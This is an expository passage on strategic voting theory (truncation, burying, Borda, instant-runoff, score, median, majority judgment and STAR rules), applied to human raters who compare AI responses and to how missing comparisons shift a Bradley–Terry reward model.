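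Domination scoring is pessimistic Borda when the ballots are partial rankings. Cumulative scoring blocks strategic omission. If a rater prefers *x* to *y*, the lead of *x* over *y* equals 1 plus the scores of everything else that *x* beats. Leaving out pairs can only lower those scores or remove some of them from the sum, so the lead cannot grow. When the A supporter skips A against B, B's lead over C stays at one point.

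This protection has a serious drawback if raters leave blanks for innocent reasons. On a full ranking of nine responses, cumulative scoring gives the first 128 points, the second 64, the third 32, and so on down to 1 and 0. If a rater runs out of time after naming a favourite, that favourite gets only 1 point, because the eight responses it beats all score 0. The rule also rewards false additions and reversals. Among the fifteen raters, B's supporters gain nothing by truncating under this rule, but they can still win by burying A.

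Under stepwise scoring, a full ranking of three or more responses has no effect, because every response lies on a closed loop of comparisons and they all get the same score. The nine full rankings from supporters of A and B would therefore not affect the result, and the six C supporters, who never compared A with B, would elect C. An A supporter could break the loop by leaving out her true preference for A over C. Her ballot would then give A two points more than C.

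### Why no scoring rule blocks omission and another misreport

Kruger and Terzopoulou prove that the only positional scoring rule that blocks both omission and addition, or both omission and flipping, is the trivial one under which every option always ties.

The proof for omission and addition uses three options. If a rule blocks omission, leaving other pairs off a ballot cannot widen the lead of *x* over *y*. If it also blocks addition, putting them back cannot widen the lead either, so the lead must be the same on every ballot that contains the preference for *x* over *y*. Because the rule treats all options alike, the lead is the same number, *d*, for every pair. If a ballot ranks A over B, B over C and A over C, then A leads B by *d* and B leads C by *d*, so A leads C by 2*d*. But A must also lead C by *d*, because the ballot contains that pair too, so *d* must be 0.

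Any two options that a rater compares then tie, whichever one she prefers. Two options that she has not linked by any chain of comparisons must also tie. Suppose one of them led. She might actually prefer the other, and omitting that preference would turn a tie into a lead for the option she likes less. With the names of the two options exchanged, the same omission would produce a lead for the option she prefers. Immunity to omission rules this out, so all scores on all ballots are equal.

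The proof for omission and flipping goes through a full ranking one place at a time. Suppose a rater prefers A to B to C but reports B above A. B now gets the score for first place, so its lead over C grows by the difference between the scores for first and second place. Because she does prefer B to C, the rule can block this flip only if those two scores are equal. Moving A further down gives the same result for each later place, so a full ranking has no effect. Kruger and Terzopoulou show that a rule under which full rankings have no effect can block omission only if it is trivial.

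Both results hold even if the only manipulation that counts is replacing one sole winner with another that the manipulator prefers. They also do not require anyone to combine two misreports on one ballot, so a designer cannot avoid them by blocking each misreport separately. The rules that do block a misreport also block it under a much broader definition of gain, in which a manipulator gains if they prefer some option in the new winning set to some option in the old one, and at least one of those two options has entered or left the winning set.

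The theorems cover only positional scoring rules, so they don't apply to a fitted Bradley–Terry model. Kruger and Terzopoulou leave open whether other kinds of rules can do better. A designer who uses a positional scoring rule can remove the incentive to withhold true preferences, but some raters will then have a reason to invent or reverse preferences.

### Later-no-harm and instant-runoff voting

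Electoral reformers often favor rules that satisfy later-no-harm, the property that supporting a less preferred option cannot make a more preferred one lose. Pessimistic and averaged Borda lack this property, which is why B's supporters made A win by ranking it second. Optimistic Borda has it in a limited form. Adding an option to the end of a short ballot cannot hurt the options already listed, but the order of the later choices can still affect whether the first choice wins.

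Under instant-runoff voting, a voter's lower choices can never hurt a higher one. The method counts first choices, eliminates the candidate with the fewest, and transfers that candidate's ballots to each voter's next remaining choice, repeating until someone has a majority of the ballots still in play. A ballot's second choice has no effect until its first choice is eliminated, so voters would seem to have no reason to leave any ranking blank.

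A counterexample with 21 voters appears in *Strange phenomena in Instant Runoff Voting*, which adapts it from a 1982 article by the political scientist Steven Brams:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | F, N, G, B |
| 5 | N, G, B, F |
| 6 | G, B, N, F |
| 7 | B, G, N, F |

F goes out first, and its three ballots pass to N. That leaves N with 8, B with 7 and G with 6, so G goes out next. G's ballots pass to B, which beats N by 13 to 8, so the three F supporters get the candidate they like least. If they had listed only F, their ballots would have dropped out of the count with F. N, with 5 votes to G's 6 and B's 7, would have gone out next, and its ballots would have passed to G, which would have beaten B by 11 to 7.

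This example does not violate later-no-harm, because F loses either way. The second choice on those three ballots harmed the third choice, G, by keeping N in the race long enough to eliminate G. Later-no-harm protects only the candidates ranked above an added choice, not those below it. Kamwa lists instant-runoff voting as immune to the truncation paradox, which is correct for three candidates but not for four, as this example shows. With three candidates, a second choice counts only after the first choice is eliminated and two candidates remain, so it can only help defeat the last choice. Brams also shows that the multi-winner version, the single transferable vote, is vulnerable to truncation when two of four candidates win seats.

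In the example, G would beat each of the others head to head, so it is the Condorcet winner. Fishburn and Brams (1984), in *Manipulability of voting by sincere truncation of preferences*, prove that no voting procedure always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one without ever rewarding truncation. Designers who want to guarantee that winner must therefore accept that voters will sometimes gain by leaving options unranked. This result is separate from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns voters who can misreport the order of their preferences. Under plurality voting, for example, only first choices count, so a voter gains nothing by leaving out the rest, but may well gain by voting for someone other than a favourite who cannot win.

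Narodytska and Walsh ask instead whether partial ballots let manipulators elect anyone they could not have elected with full ones. Under single-winner instant-runoff voting, they do not. If a group can elect *p* with partial ballots, it can also elect *p* by adding *p* to the end of any ballot that lacks it and then listing everyone else in any order. The additions matter only after all of a ballot's original choices have been eliminated, and the ballot then counts for *p*. The three F supporters, for example, could have elected G with the full but false ranking F, G, N, B. So truncation can beat an honest full ranking under this rule, but requiring full rankings would not prevent the manipulation, because voters could get the same result by ranking candidates falsely.

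Partial ballots create new opportunities for strategic voting under Borda and under Copeland's rule, which scores each candidate by head-to-head wins minus losses. In Narodytska and Walsh's example for Copeland, three voters report the rankings A, B, C, P; B, C, A, P; and P, C, A, B. A fourth voter wants P to win. If she names only P, then P ties with each rival, while A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. All four candidates score zero, and P can win the tie-break. If she must rank everyone, any order she gives A, B and C breaks this cycle and lifts one of them above P.

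Partial ballots can also make a manipulation easier to find. With full rankings, working out how two voters can elect a chosen candidate under Borda is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. With pessimistic scoring of partial ballots, it is easy, because both voters just rank that candidate and nobody else. Under the averaged convention and the modified Borda count, finding the manipulation is still NP-hard. Narodytska and Walsh acknowledge that this protection is weak, since a problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy in typical elections. With only a handful of responses to one prompt, a computer could try every possible ballot.

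### Truncation in real elections

Many voters shorten their ballots when the rules allow it. In the Irish general election of 1992, Dublin North had 12 candidates and 43,941 voters. According to Narodytska and Walsh, the median voter ranked 4 candidates, and 8.3% of voters ranked all 12. In Dublin West, which had 9 candidates, the median was also 4, and 12.7% of voters ranked all 9.

Little of this truncation need be strategic. Ireland uses the single transferable vote, under which later choices cannot harm earlier ones, so a voter who cares mainly about her favourite gains nothing by stopping early. In the Alaska race described earlier, almost four in five of Sarah Vance's supporters ranked nobody else. She had a majority of first choices, so instant-runoff voting would never have counted their lower rankings. Evidently, many people leave blanks even when they have almost nothing to gain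 by it. A high rate of truncation among raters would therefore be poor evidence of strategy.

It is harder to establish how often voluntary truncation changes the winner, since the ballots do not show what voters would have added. Researchers have better data on the related effect of official limits on how many candidates a voter may rank, such as Minneapolis's limit of three. Dickerson, Martin and McCune (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation on Ranked-Choice Electoral Outcomes*, took 1,171 elections in which voters could rank as many candidates as they liked and no candidate had a majority of first choices. They deleted every choice below a given rank and recounted the ballots by instant-runoff voting. For each limit, they used only the elections with enough candidates for it to matter.

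| Ranks kept | Elections | Same winner as without a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,171 | 76.1% |
| 2 | 1,139 | 89.7% |
| 3 | 1,073 | 96.8% |
| 4 | 926 | 98.9% |
| 5 | 708 | 99.7% |

A limit of three ranks changed about one result in thirty. This may overstate the effect in ordinary single-winner elections, because most of the data came from Scottish council wards that elect several members. The researchers recounted these wards as if each had one seat, and they note that such contests tend to be close. Of the 132 elections that actually had one winner, only three had a different winner under any limit of two or more ranks. One was the 2021 Republican primary for a New York City council seat, which Mario Kepi wins with a limit of one or two ranks and David Carr wins with a limit of three or four. Earlier simulations had suggested far larger effects. In one model with random preferences, a limit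 of two ranks changed the winner in about 20% of four-candidate elections and 40% of six-candidate ones.

These recounts shorten every ballot at the same rank and assume that the limit doesn't change how people vote. Strategic truncation is one-sided, as when B's supporters stop after B while A's supporters rank more candidates, and a small group can choose to do it where the race is close. The recounts also cover only instant-runoff voting, which never uses most lower choices. Borda counts all of them, so the reassuring figure for three ranks doesn't apply to it. The figure for a single rank is still relevant to interfaces that record only a user's favourite, because lower choices changed the winner in almost a quarter of these elections.

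## Skipped and extreme ratings under sums, averages and medians

A rater who ranks B first can only rank A lower or leave it out. With ratings, each response gets its own score, so a rater can give A a 5 without lowering B's score. Supporters of rated ballots therefore expect voters to score every candidate they have a view about. Supporters of instant-runoff voting expect them to bullet vote, scoring only their favorite, because points for a second choice can still defeat the first. Each prediction holds in part for the fifteen raters, depending on how a rule combines the scores and treats blanks.

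Suppose 15 people rate A, B and C from 0 to 5. A's five supporters give A 5, B 3 and C 0. B's four supporters give B 5, A 3 and C 0. C's six supporters give C 5 and skip A and B. The table shows the scores if everyone rates honestly and if B's supporters try to help B. Winners are in bold.

| Rule | Honest ratings | B's four skip A | B's four rate A 0 | B's four rate A 0 and A's five rate B 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
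| Sum, blank counts as 0 | **A 37**, B 35, C 30 | A 25, **B 35**, C 30 | A 25, **B 35**, C 30 | A 25, B 20, **C 30** |
| Average of the ratings given | **A 4.11**, B 3.89, C 2.00 | **A 5.00**, B 3.89, C 2.00 | A 2.78, **B 3.89**, C 2.00 | **A 2.78**, B 2.22, C 2.00 |
| Median of the ratings given | **A 5**, B 3, C 0 | **A 5**, B 3, C 0 | **A 5**, B 3, C 0 | **A 5**, B 0, C 0 |
| Median, blank counts as 0 | **A 3**, B 3, C 0 (tie-break) | A 0, **B 3**, C 0 | A 0, **B 3**, C 0 | A 0, B 0, **C 0** (tie-break) |

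### Sums and averages

Score voting, also called range voting, elects the candidate with the highest sum or average. When blanks count as 0, skipping A has the same effect as rating it 0. A single B supporter can change the winner by doing either, because A's total drops from 37 to 34 while B's stays at 35. Under pessimistic Borda, this took two supporters. If both camps withhold points from each other's candidate, C wins, as in the Burr dilemma. Scoring each response separately does not remove that dilemma, because the winner still depends on how the scores compare.

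A neutral default makes skipping less useful. If each blank counts as 2.5, the honest totals are A 52, B 50 and C 30. Each B supporter who skips A lowers A's total by only half a point, so if all four skip it, A and B tie at 50. They can still all rate A 0, which cuts its total to 40.

Averaging the ratings given has a stranger effect. When B's supporters skip A, they remove the four lowest ratings that A has, and its average rises to 5. Suppose *n* other raters give a response an average of *m*. A further rating of *r* moves the average to

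$$m+\frac{r-m}{n+1},$$

while a blank leaves it at *m*. Skipping therefore hurts a rival only if the rater honestly thinks better of it than the others do, and even then a 0 hurts it at least as much. As long as somebody else has rated the rival, a rater who wants to harm it never needs a blank. So this rule removes the main motive for strategic omission and leaves the motive for extreme ratings. One B supporter who rates A 0 lowers A's average to 3.78, below B's 3.89.

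As with burying under optimistic Borda, the rater has to report an opinion she doesn't hold, which may deter some raters. The false 0 also appears in the data, so a developer can compare it with her other answers.

Retaliation also has a different result under averaging. When both camps rate each other's favourite 0, A wins with an average of 2.78, because the blanks from C's six supporters are left out of the calculation. If those six also rated A and B 0, C would win with 2.00, against 1.67 for A and 1.33 for B.

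Averages are more vulnerable to ratings skipped without strategic intent. If the nine people who dislike C don't get around to rating it, only the ratings from its six admirers count, and C wins with an average of 5. C still wins if only eight of the nine leave it blank. The quorum rules and added zero votes described earlier are meant to prevent this.

### Medians and the rater who wants an accurate grade

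In the third row of the table, B's supporters cannot change A's median. Five of the nine raters give A a 5, so the median is 5 whether the other four give 3s, give 0s or skip A. An average depends on how far a rating lies from the rest, while a median depends only on which side of the middle it falls. The statistician Francis Galton recommended the middle estimate for juries in 1907 because averaging gives "a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness".

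Under the median, a rater who wants a response's final grade to be as close as possible to the grade she thinks it deserves can do no better than to grade honestly, whatever the other raters do. Suppose she thinks it deserves a 4. If the median is below 4, her 4 already counts as a grade above the median, so raising it to 5 changes nothing, and lowering it can only move the median further from 4. The same reasoning applies in reverse if the median is above 4, and if the median is 4, she already has what she wants. Skipping the response can't help her either, because adding her honest grade can move the median towards 4 but never past it.

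Balinski and Laraki, in *Judge*, consider rules that turn the grades for one candidate into a final grade. The rules must treat voters alike, return any grade that everyone gives, and never lower the final grade when voters raise theirs. For voters who care about the final grade, the only such rules that are strategyproof are those that pick the *k*th highest grade for some fixed *k*, such as the highest, the median or the lowest. Balinski and Laraki credit this result to the economist Hervé Moulin, who stated it in 1980 for candidates arranged along a line. The average is not strategyproof. If four raters give a response 4 and a fifth thinks it deserves 3, her honest rating produces an average of 3.8, while a 0 produces 3.2, which is closer to what she wants.

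Another way to protect such a rater is to have a computer work out each voter's strategy, the proposal LeGrand (2008) starts from in *Computational Aspects of Approval Voting and Declared-Strategy Voting*. Each rater reports the final score she would like to see, and the system publishes the average that would result if everyone exaggerated as far as it helped them. For A, five raters would like a 5 and four would like a 3. The five give 5s and the four give scores low enough to bring the average down to 3. At that point no rater can bring the average closer to the score she wants, so A's score is 3. The same calculation gives B a 3 and C a 2. LeGrand shows that systems of this kind never reward a rater for misstating the score she wants.

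That guarantee, like Moulin's, concerns a single response's score, not which response wins. B's four supporters may honestly think that A deserves a 3 and still want B to win. Under LeGrand's method, A and B tie at 3 when they rate honestly, but if all four claimed that A deserved 0, A's score would fall to 2.78 and B would win.

Medians have the same limit, although the third row of the table doesn't show it. A is safe there only because C's six supporters left A blank. If they had given both A and B a 0, both medians would have been 3, and a B supporter could have tipped the result by lowering her grade for A. The fourth row shows the result when the rule counts those blanks as zeros. How a rule treats other people's blanks can therefore determine whether a strategic rater can change the result.

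The kind of rater a developer has depends partly on what the scores are for. A rater asked how helpful an answer is may well care about the score itself, but one who wants a product recommended cares which answer ranks first, and Moulin's result gives that rater no reason to be honest.

### Majority judgment

Balinski and Laraki designed majority judgment, the best-known highest-median rule, for juries and elections. Voters grade each candidate in words, on a scale such as "Excellent" to "Reject". A candidate's majority-grade is the median grade, or the lower of the two middle grades if the number of grades is even. The candidate with the highest majority-grade wins.

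Ties are common on a short scale. To break one, the rule removes one copy of the shared median grade from each tied candidate, finds the new medians, and repeats until they differ. With an odd number of voters, this is the same as comparing the middle grades, then the next grade below, the next above, and so on outwards. In the fourth row of the table, A's fifteen grades are five 5s, four 3s and six 0s, and B's are four 5s, five 3s and six 0s. The first six grades compared are the same for both, but the seventh is 5 for A and 3 for B, so A wins.

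If just one B supporter skips A, this result reverses. A's median is still 3, but the next grade below it is now 0, while B's is 3. With these ballots, reversing the result takes the same number of skips under majority judgment as under a simple sum.

By default, Balinski and Laraki count a missing grade as "to Reject", because they want voters to evaluate every candidate and candidates to address every voter. They accept that a jury may need an explicit "No opinion" option, which they would count in one of two ways. The first replaces each "No opinion" with the majority-grade of the opinions people did express. The second, for large electorates, treats the expressed opinions as a sample and compares percentages. With the first method, the six blanks for A become 5s and the six for B become 3s, so A wins by 5 to 3 and B's supporters can't change the result. Under the default, a rater in this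 example can gain by skipping, even though the default is meant to encourage people to grade everyone.

#### How much protection it gives

Balinski and Laraki prove that no method of their type is strategyproof for voters who care about the order of the candidates. Rules that pick the *k*th highest grade, such as the median, offer partial protection. Suppose A's final grade is above B's and a voter prefers B. She may be able to lower A's final grade or raise B's, but not both, as she could under a sum. She can raise B's final grade only if her honest grade for B is no higher than it. Her honest grade for A is lower still, so it is already below A's final grade, and lowering it further would change nothing.

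They also add the number of voters who can raise a final grade to the number who can lower it. With *n* voters, this total can reach 2*n* for an average, because every voter may be able to move it either way, but it never exceeds *n* + 1 for a median. In the worst case, someone looking for a voter to bribe could use any voter under averaging, but only about half of them under a median.

A 2001 figure-skating contest, in which nine judges scored six leading skaters, illustrates the difference for a small panel. Under averaging, each judge could have obtained exactly the final order they favoured by changing their own scores, without even reordering the skaters on their ballot. Under majority judgment, one judge could have obtained their full order, four could have swapped two neighbouring skaters, two could have moved one skater up by two or three places, and two could have done nothing useful.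 None could have changed first or second place. This assumes that the original scores were honest and that each judge cared only about the order of finish. The difference is still striking for a panel of nine, which is about as many raters as one might hope to have for a single response. With only one or two raters, a median offers much less protection.

Balinski and Laraki also ran simulations on ballots from two trials held alongside the 2011 French Socialist primary. They drew random samples of 101 or 151 ballots and had 30% of the voters who preferred the runner-up give that candidate the best possible mark and the winner the worst. The table shows how often this changed the winner.

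| Trial and rule | 101 ballots | 151 ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Alfortville, majority judgment | 0% | 0% |
| Alfortville, plurality | 0% | 0% |
| Alfortville, approval voting | 33.2% | 75.8% |
| Fresnes, majority judgment | 10.7% | 44.1% |
| Fresnes, plurality | 17.8% | 50.1% |
| Fresnes, Borda | 99.9% | 100% |

The Alfortville comparison provides little evidence about the rules. François Hollande led comfortably there under majority judgment and plurality, but under approval voting he led by only 87.3% to 85.2%, as Balinski and Laraki acknowledge. At Fresnes, majority judgment did better than plurality by about six or seven percentage points and far better than Borda. Neither trial tested score voting, the obvious alternative to majority judgment.

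#### Objections to it

In a review that Balinski and Laraki quote, the political scientist Steven Brams doubts that voters in real elections would use the middle of the scale. He expects them to give favourites the top grade and serious competitors the bottom one. Balinski and Laraki answer that majority judgment would then become approval voting. They also argue that extreme grades are risky for a voter who ranks A well above B and B well above C, because a top grade for B may harm A and a bottom grade for B may help C.

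They cite as evidence a real vote in which nineteen fellows at Harvard chose the winner of a journalism prize from five nominees. Most of the judges used several grades, but one judge's ballot had one nominee as "Outstanding" and the other four as "Neutral", the lowest grade. An unmarked line also counted as "Neutral", so the published grades don't show whether that judge thought little of the four or never graded them. A jury choosing among nominees it admires may also have less reason to exaggerate than partisans do.

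A second objection to the median is that it can reward a voter for staying away, which voting theorists call the no-show paradox. In Balinski and Laraki's example, seven voters use a scale from 0 to 20. A's grades are 20, 17, 15, 15, 12, 11 and 7, and B's are 18, 17, 16, 14, 13, 10 and 5. A wins with a median of 15 to B's 14. An eighth voter then gives A 6 and B 4. With eight grades, the median is taken as the lower of the middle two, which is 12 for A and 13 for B, so B wins even though the eighth voter preferred A. A would have won if she had left both blank or given A 20 and B 0.

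Balinski and Laraki reply that this can happen only when the late voter grades both candidates low or both high. If she gives A at least its current majority-grade and B something lower, A stays ahead. They add that she may care more about lowering two undeserved grades than about who wins. That seems fair for a rater who wants accurate scores, but it doesn't help one who wants A to win. They regard the problem as negligible in large electorates and impossible in juries where every judge must take part, but raters who may skip responses fit neither case.

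Averages have the same defect when different numbers of people rate each response. Suppose A has a single rating of 5 and B has nine ratings that average 4. A new rater who gives A 2 and B 1 lowers A's average to 3.5 and B's to 3.7, so A falls behind B even though she honestly rated A higher. Sums avoid this, because rating A higher than B always improves A's total relative to B's.

Medians also don't reflect how many raters prefer one response to another. Suppose nine judges grade two candidates out of 20. Four give A 12 and B 16, one gives A 12 and B 8, and four give A 4 and B 8. Eight of the nine prefer B, yet A wins with a median of 12 to B's 8. Balinski and Laraki reply that the example is artificial and that a majority did judge A to deserve at least 12 and B at most 8. The strength of that reply depends on whether the judges mean the same thing by a 12.

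### Bucklin voting and steps left unused

Majority judgment resembles Bucklin voting, an older American system. Under Bucklin, voters rank candidates. If nobody has a majority of first choices, officials add everyone's second choices at full value, then third choices, until somebody has a majority. If several candidates reach a majority in the same round, the one with the most votes wins. Grand Junction, Colorado, adopted the system in 1909, and dozens of other cities followed. Many voters stopped giving second choices because these could help defeat their first choice, and the system got a bad reputation for this practice, known as bullet voting. In Cleveland's 1921 election for mayor, 72% of voters marked only one preference. Some of them may have had no second preference, so at most 72% left out choices strategically.

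No option has the 8 first choices needed for a majority of the 15 raters. Adding second choices gives A and B 9 each. If B's supporters name only B, B wins with 9 to C's 6 and A's 5. If A's supporters also name only A, no option reaches a majority, and C leads with its 6 first choices.

Under Bucklin, a voter's second choice always enters the count in the second round, however weak her support for it. One argument, sometimes credited to the inventors of majority judgment, is that grades solve this problem because voters can "skip" some of them. Skipping here means leaving steps of the scale unused while still grading every candidate. For example, a B supporter can give A a 1 and leave 4, 3 and 2 unused, so her support for A matters only if the count gets down to 1.

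The example of the fifteen raters gives this some support. If blanks count as 0 and each camp gives the other's favourite a 1, then under majority judgment A and B each have a median of 1, C has a median of 0, and A wins on the tie-break, so the token grades keep C from winning. Under a sum, the same ballots give A 29, B 25 and C 30, so C wins despite the token grades.

The graded ballot gives a cautious rater a safer way to express weak support, but a determined rater can still gain by withholding it. If A's supporters give B a 1, B's supporters can make B win by lowering A from 1 to 0. If A's supporters then lower B to 0 as well, all three medians are 0 and C wins the tie-break.

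### Approval voting and the meaning of a sincere bullet vote

Approval voting is score voting with only two scores, 1 and 0, so every rating is extreme and an unticked candidate is the same as a rejected one. FairVote, which campaigns for instant-runoff voting, groups approval voting with Bucklin. FairVote's *IRV encourages sincere voting rather than disingenuous tactical voting* says the "smart" voter with a strong first preference ticks nobody else. The earlier example of a voter facing different ties showed that this is good advice when the race is between her first and second choices, but bad advice when it is between her second and last.

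Defenders of approval voting often call it unusually sincere, which is true under LeGrand's definition of weak sincerity. A ballot is weakly sincere if the voter approves one candidate and not another only when she prefers the first. A voter who likes A, then B, then C, then D would break this rule by approving A and C but not B. LeGrand, following the political scientist Samuel Merrill, calls that a "skipping ballot", a term unrelated to unrated responses. If she knows how everyone else will vote, she never needs such a ballot. If C and D are tied for first, also approving B does no harm, and if A and B are tied, she should drop C.

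However, approving only A is also weakly sincere, as is approving A and B, or all of A, B and C. The definition rules out false statements of preference but lets a voter leave out any number of preferences by treating candidates alike. FairVote's complaint about bullet votes and the defenders' claim about sincerity can therefore both be correct.

Wolitzky (2009) defines a stricter condition in *Fully sincere voting*. A rule is fully sincere if a voter wants to support any option she prefers to what would happen if she withheld that vote, and never gains by supporting a worse option over a better one. No deterministic rule can satisfy this, because one extra vote usually doesn't change the winner, so the voter has no reason to cast it. Wolitzky finds that the most responsive fully sincere rule based only on vote totals chooses each option with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

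If the nine raters who dislike C approve both A and B, the votes are 9, 9 and 6. Under Wolitzky's rule, A and B would each win 37.5% of the time and C 25%. A rater who supports B would approve A if she preferred it to the lottery she would face otherwise, so she would no longer have to guess which two responses were in contention. However, a response that nine of fifteen people like least would win a quarter of the time, which is a large drawback even in exchange for honest ballots.

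How often people bullet vote under approval voting varies widely. Balinski and Laraki report an election for president of the Social Choice and Welfare Society in which 49 of the 52 members who disclosed their rankings of the three candidates approved exactly one. In an experiment during the French presidential election of 2002, with sixteen candidates and more than 2,500 participants, the average ballot approved about three. In the Alfortville trial, the average was 3.7 out of six. The society's members study voting professionally and were filling a real office, while the French ballots decided nothing. But the members also had fewer candidates to approve, so the comparison can't show how much of their bullet voting was strategic.

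### Adding a runoff

STAR Voting ends with a runoff meant to make middling scores safer. The two candidates with the highest totals advance, and each ballot counts as one full vote for whichever finalist it scored higher. So a voter who gives her second choice 1 star and her last choice 0 casts a full vote for her second choice if those two are the finalists. The campaign site STAR Voting argues that this gives people a reason to score everyone honestly. It concedes that the system fails later-no-harm, but maintains that bullet voting is "not a viable or effective strategy".

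The fifteen raters are a counterexample. With honest scores, A and B reach the runoff, and A wins by 5 to 4 while C's supporters express no preference. If B's four supporters leave A blank, A's total falls to 25 and C replaces A in the runoff, where B beats C by 9 to 6. However, the runoff makes the tactic harder, because three of the four must take part to push A below C's 30 points, whereas one was enough under a simple sum.

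It also changes which tactic is best. If B's supporters give A 1 star instead of a blank, A's total is 29, still too low to reach the runoff. Suppose A's supporters respond by cutting B's score too. If both camps leave the other's favourite blank, C meets A in the runoff and wins by 6 to 5, because B's supporters have scored A and C equally. If both camps give 1 star instead, C and A meet again, but all nine ballots from the two camps favour A, who wins. The site is right that a single star can prevent the worst outcome. But here it encourages a token score, and a reward model trained on that score would greatly underestimate B's supporters' opinion of A.

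The STAR Voting site cites thousands of elections and polls in which most voters scored several candidates. In one of them, the Independent Party of Oregon's 2020 primary, each of three races had one Republican and several candidates further left. Many Republican voters gave their candidate 5 and everyone else 0, while most voters on the left spread their scores. In all three races the winner had the highest total and would have beaten every rival head to head. This fits the site's explanation that people bullet vote when they like only one candidate, as C's supporters do, but the results would look much the same if some of those zeros were tactical. The site also quotes FairVote's figure that about 32% of voters in a typical ranked-choice election name a single candidate, which suggests that each campaign can point to bullet votes in the other's system.

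### How vulnerable rated rules are overall

*Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2011) uses simulations to estimate how often, under each of eight voting rules, some group of voters could change their ballots and elect someone they all prefer to the original winner. The simulated voters' opinions come from three sources. In the first, voters and candidates have random positions on political issues, and voters prefer candidates close to them. In the second, every voter's opinions are independent and random. The third uses American survey respondents' ratings of politicians from 0 to 100, collected in presidential election years from 1968 to 2008, with elections built from every possible subset of the politicians.

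Score voting and approval voting were among the most vulnerable rules, together with Borda and Coombs, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last-place votes. Instant-runoff voting was the least vulnerable. The rated rules gave voters less reason than plurality does to exaggerate support for a compromise candidate, but much more reason to mark down a strong rival. Green-Armytage calls any such marking down "burying", including when B's supporters rate A 0, even though this puts A level with C rather than below it.

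This is evidence against the claim that rated ballots resist strategy. It also weakens Balinski and Laraki's assertion that adding up points is more open to manipulation than any other method, since Borda and Coombs belong to the same group. The eight rules did not include majority judgment. Like Kamwa's percentages for truncation, these estimates measure opportunities that a group of voters would still have to find and use.

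Rankings of this kind also depend on which opinions the simulation includes. Teplova and Ianovski (2022), in *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda*, tried to avoid this dependence. They call one rule more manipulable than another only if a voter can manipulate it in every case where a voter can manipulate the other. They applied this test to rules under which each voter approves exactly *k* candidates. For any two values of *k*, they found that some sets of opinions allow manipulation only under the first and others only under the second, so neither value is more manipulable. The test also can't rank versions of Borda that award points only to the top *k* places, except in some cases with two voters.

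Their result is consistent with Green-Armytage's, because one rule can be manipulable far more often than another and still resist manipulation in some cases where the other does not. It does mean that how often a rule can be manipulated depends on the population as well as the rule. American voters judging well-known politicians all rate the same people, but raters who each see a few responses, and skip some of those, could produce a different ordering of the rules.

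## How leaving out a true comparison can change a reward model

Developers usually convert every kind of ballot to pairs before training, so a blank affects a reward model only by removing some of those pairs. Which ones it removes depends on the conversion method.

### From ballots to pairs

A full ranking of *K* responses yields *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's account of an early procedure in which labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt.

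The effect of a shortened ballot depends on how the developer turns it into comparisons. Suppose a rater prefers B, then A, then C, but submits a ranking that names only B. If the developer assumes that everything on a ballot beats everything missing from it, the ballot yields B over A and B over C, but no comparison of A with C. If the developer pairs only responses that the rater has ranked or rated, the ballot yields no comparisons. In an interface that asks only for pairwise comparisons, the rater can produce the first result by answering both questions about B and skipping the one about A and C.

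### Why a complete fit follows the Borda count

Suppose the developer knows, for every pair of responses, the share $p_{ij}$ of raters who prefer *i* to *j*, with each indifferent rater counting as half. Suppose also that each response can take any score, whatever the others get. With all pairs weighted equally, the Bradley–Terry loss is

$$L(r)=-\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

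At the minimum, a tiny change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to $r_i$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}=\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

The left side is the Borda count of response *i*, divided by the number of raters. The right side is the total that the fitted model predicts. Adding ½, which is $\sigma(0)$, to both sides lets the right-hand sum run over every response, including *i* itself:

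$$\text{Borda}_i+\tfrac12=F(r_i),\qquad F(t)=\sum_j\sigma(t-r_j)$$

*F* is the same strictly increasing function of *t* for every response, so one response scores higher than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) state the theorem for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They infer from voting theory, rather than from evidence about annotators, that annotators may have an incentive to misreport, because voters under Borda do.

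If every rater prefers *i* to *j*, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap between the scores of *i* and *j* widens. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that no finite gap is then best for that pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore repair the theorem by adding a small penalty on the squares of the scores, which guarantees a single finite solution. The penalty adds to *F* another term that rises with *t*, so the ordering result still holds.

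A reward model that follows Borda counts a response's record against third options as much as its record against its main rival. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red, green, blue, and three rank blue, red, green. A majority ranks blue first, but Borda gives red 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Without green, blue would win 3 to 2. Blue's supporters help red win by truthfully reporting that they prefer red to green.

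### What changes when pairs are missing

Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times raters chose *i* over *j*, and $n_{ij}$ the number of times they compared the two. The condition for the best fit becomes

$$\sum_{j\neq i}w_{ij}=\sum_{j\neq i}n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

The model's predicted number of wins for each response must equal the response's actual number of wins. The right side now depends on how often *i* was compared with each opponent, so *F* is no longer the same function for every response and the proof no longer holds. A response with few wins can score well if its opponents were strong.

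In the extreme case, nobody answers a question about one of the pairs. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) consider three equal groups whose rankings, from best to worst, are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. With all three pairs in the data, the reward model scores A, B and C equally. Without the comparison of A and C, it puts A first, 0.69 above B and 1.39 above C. If the comparison of A and B is missing instead, B comes first.

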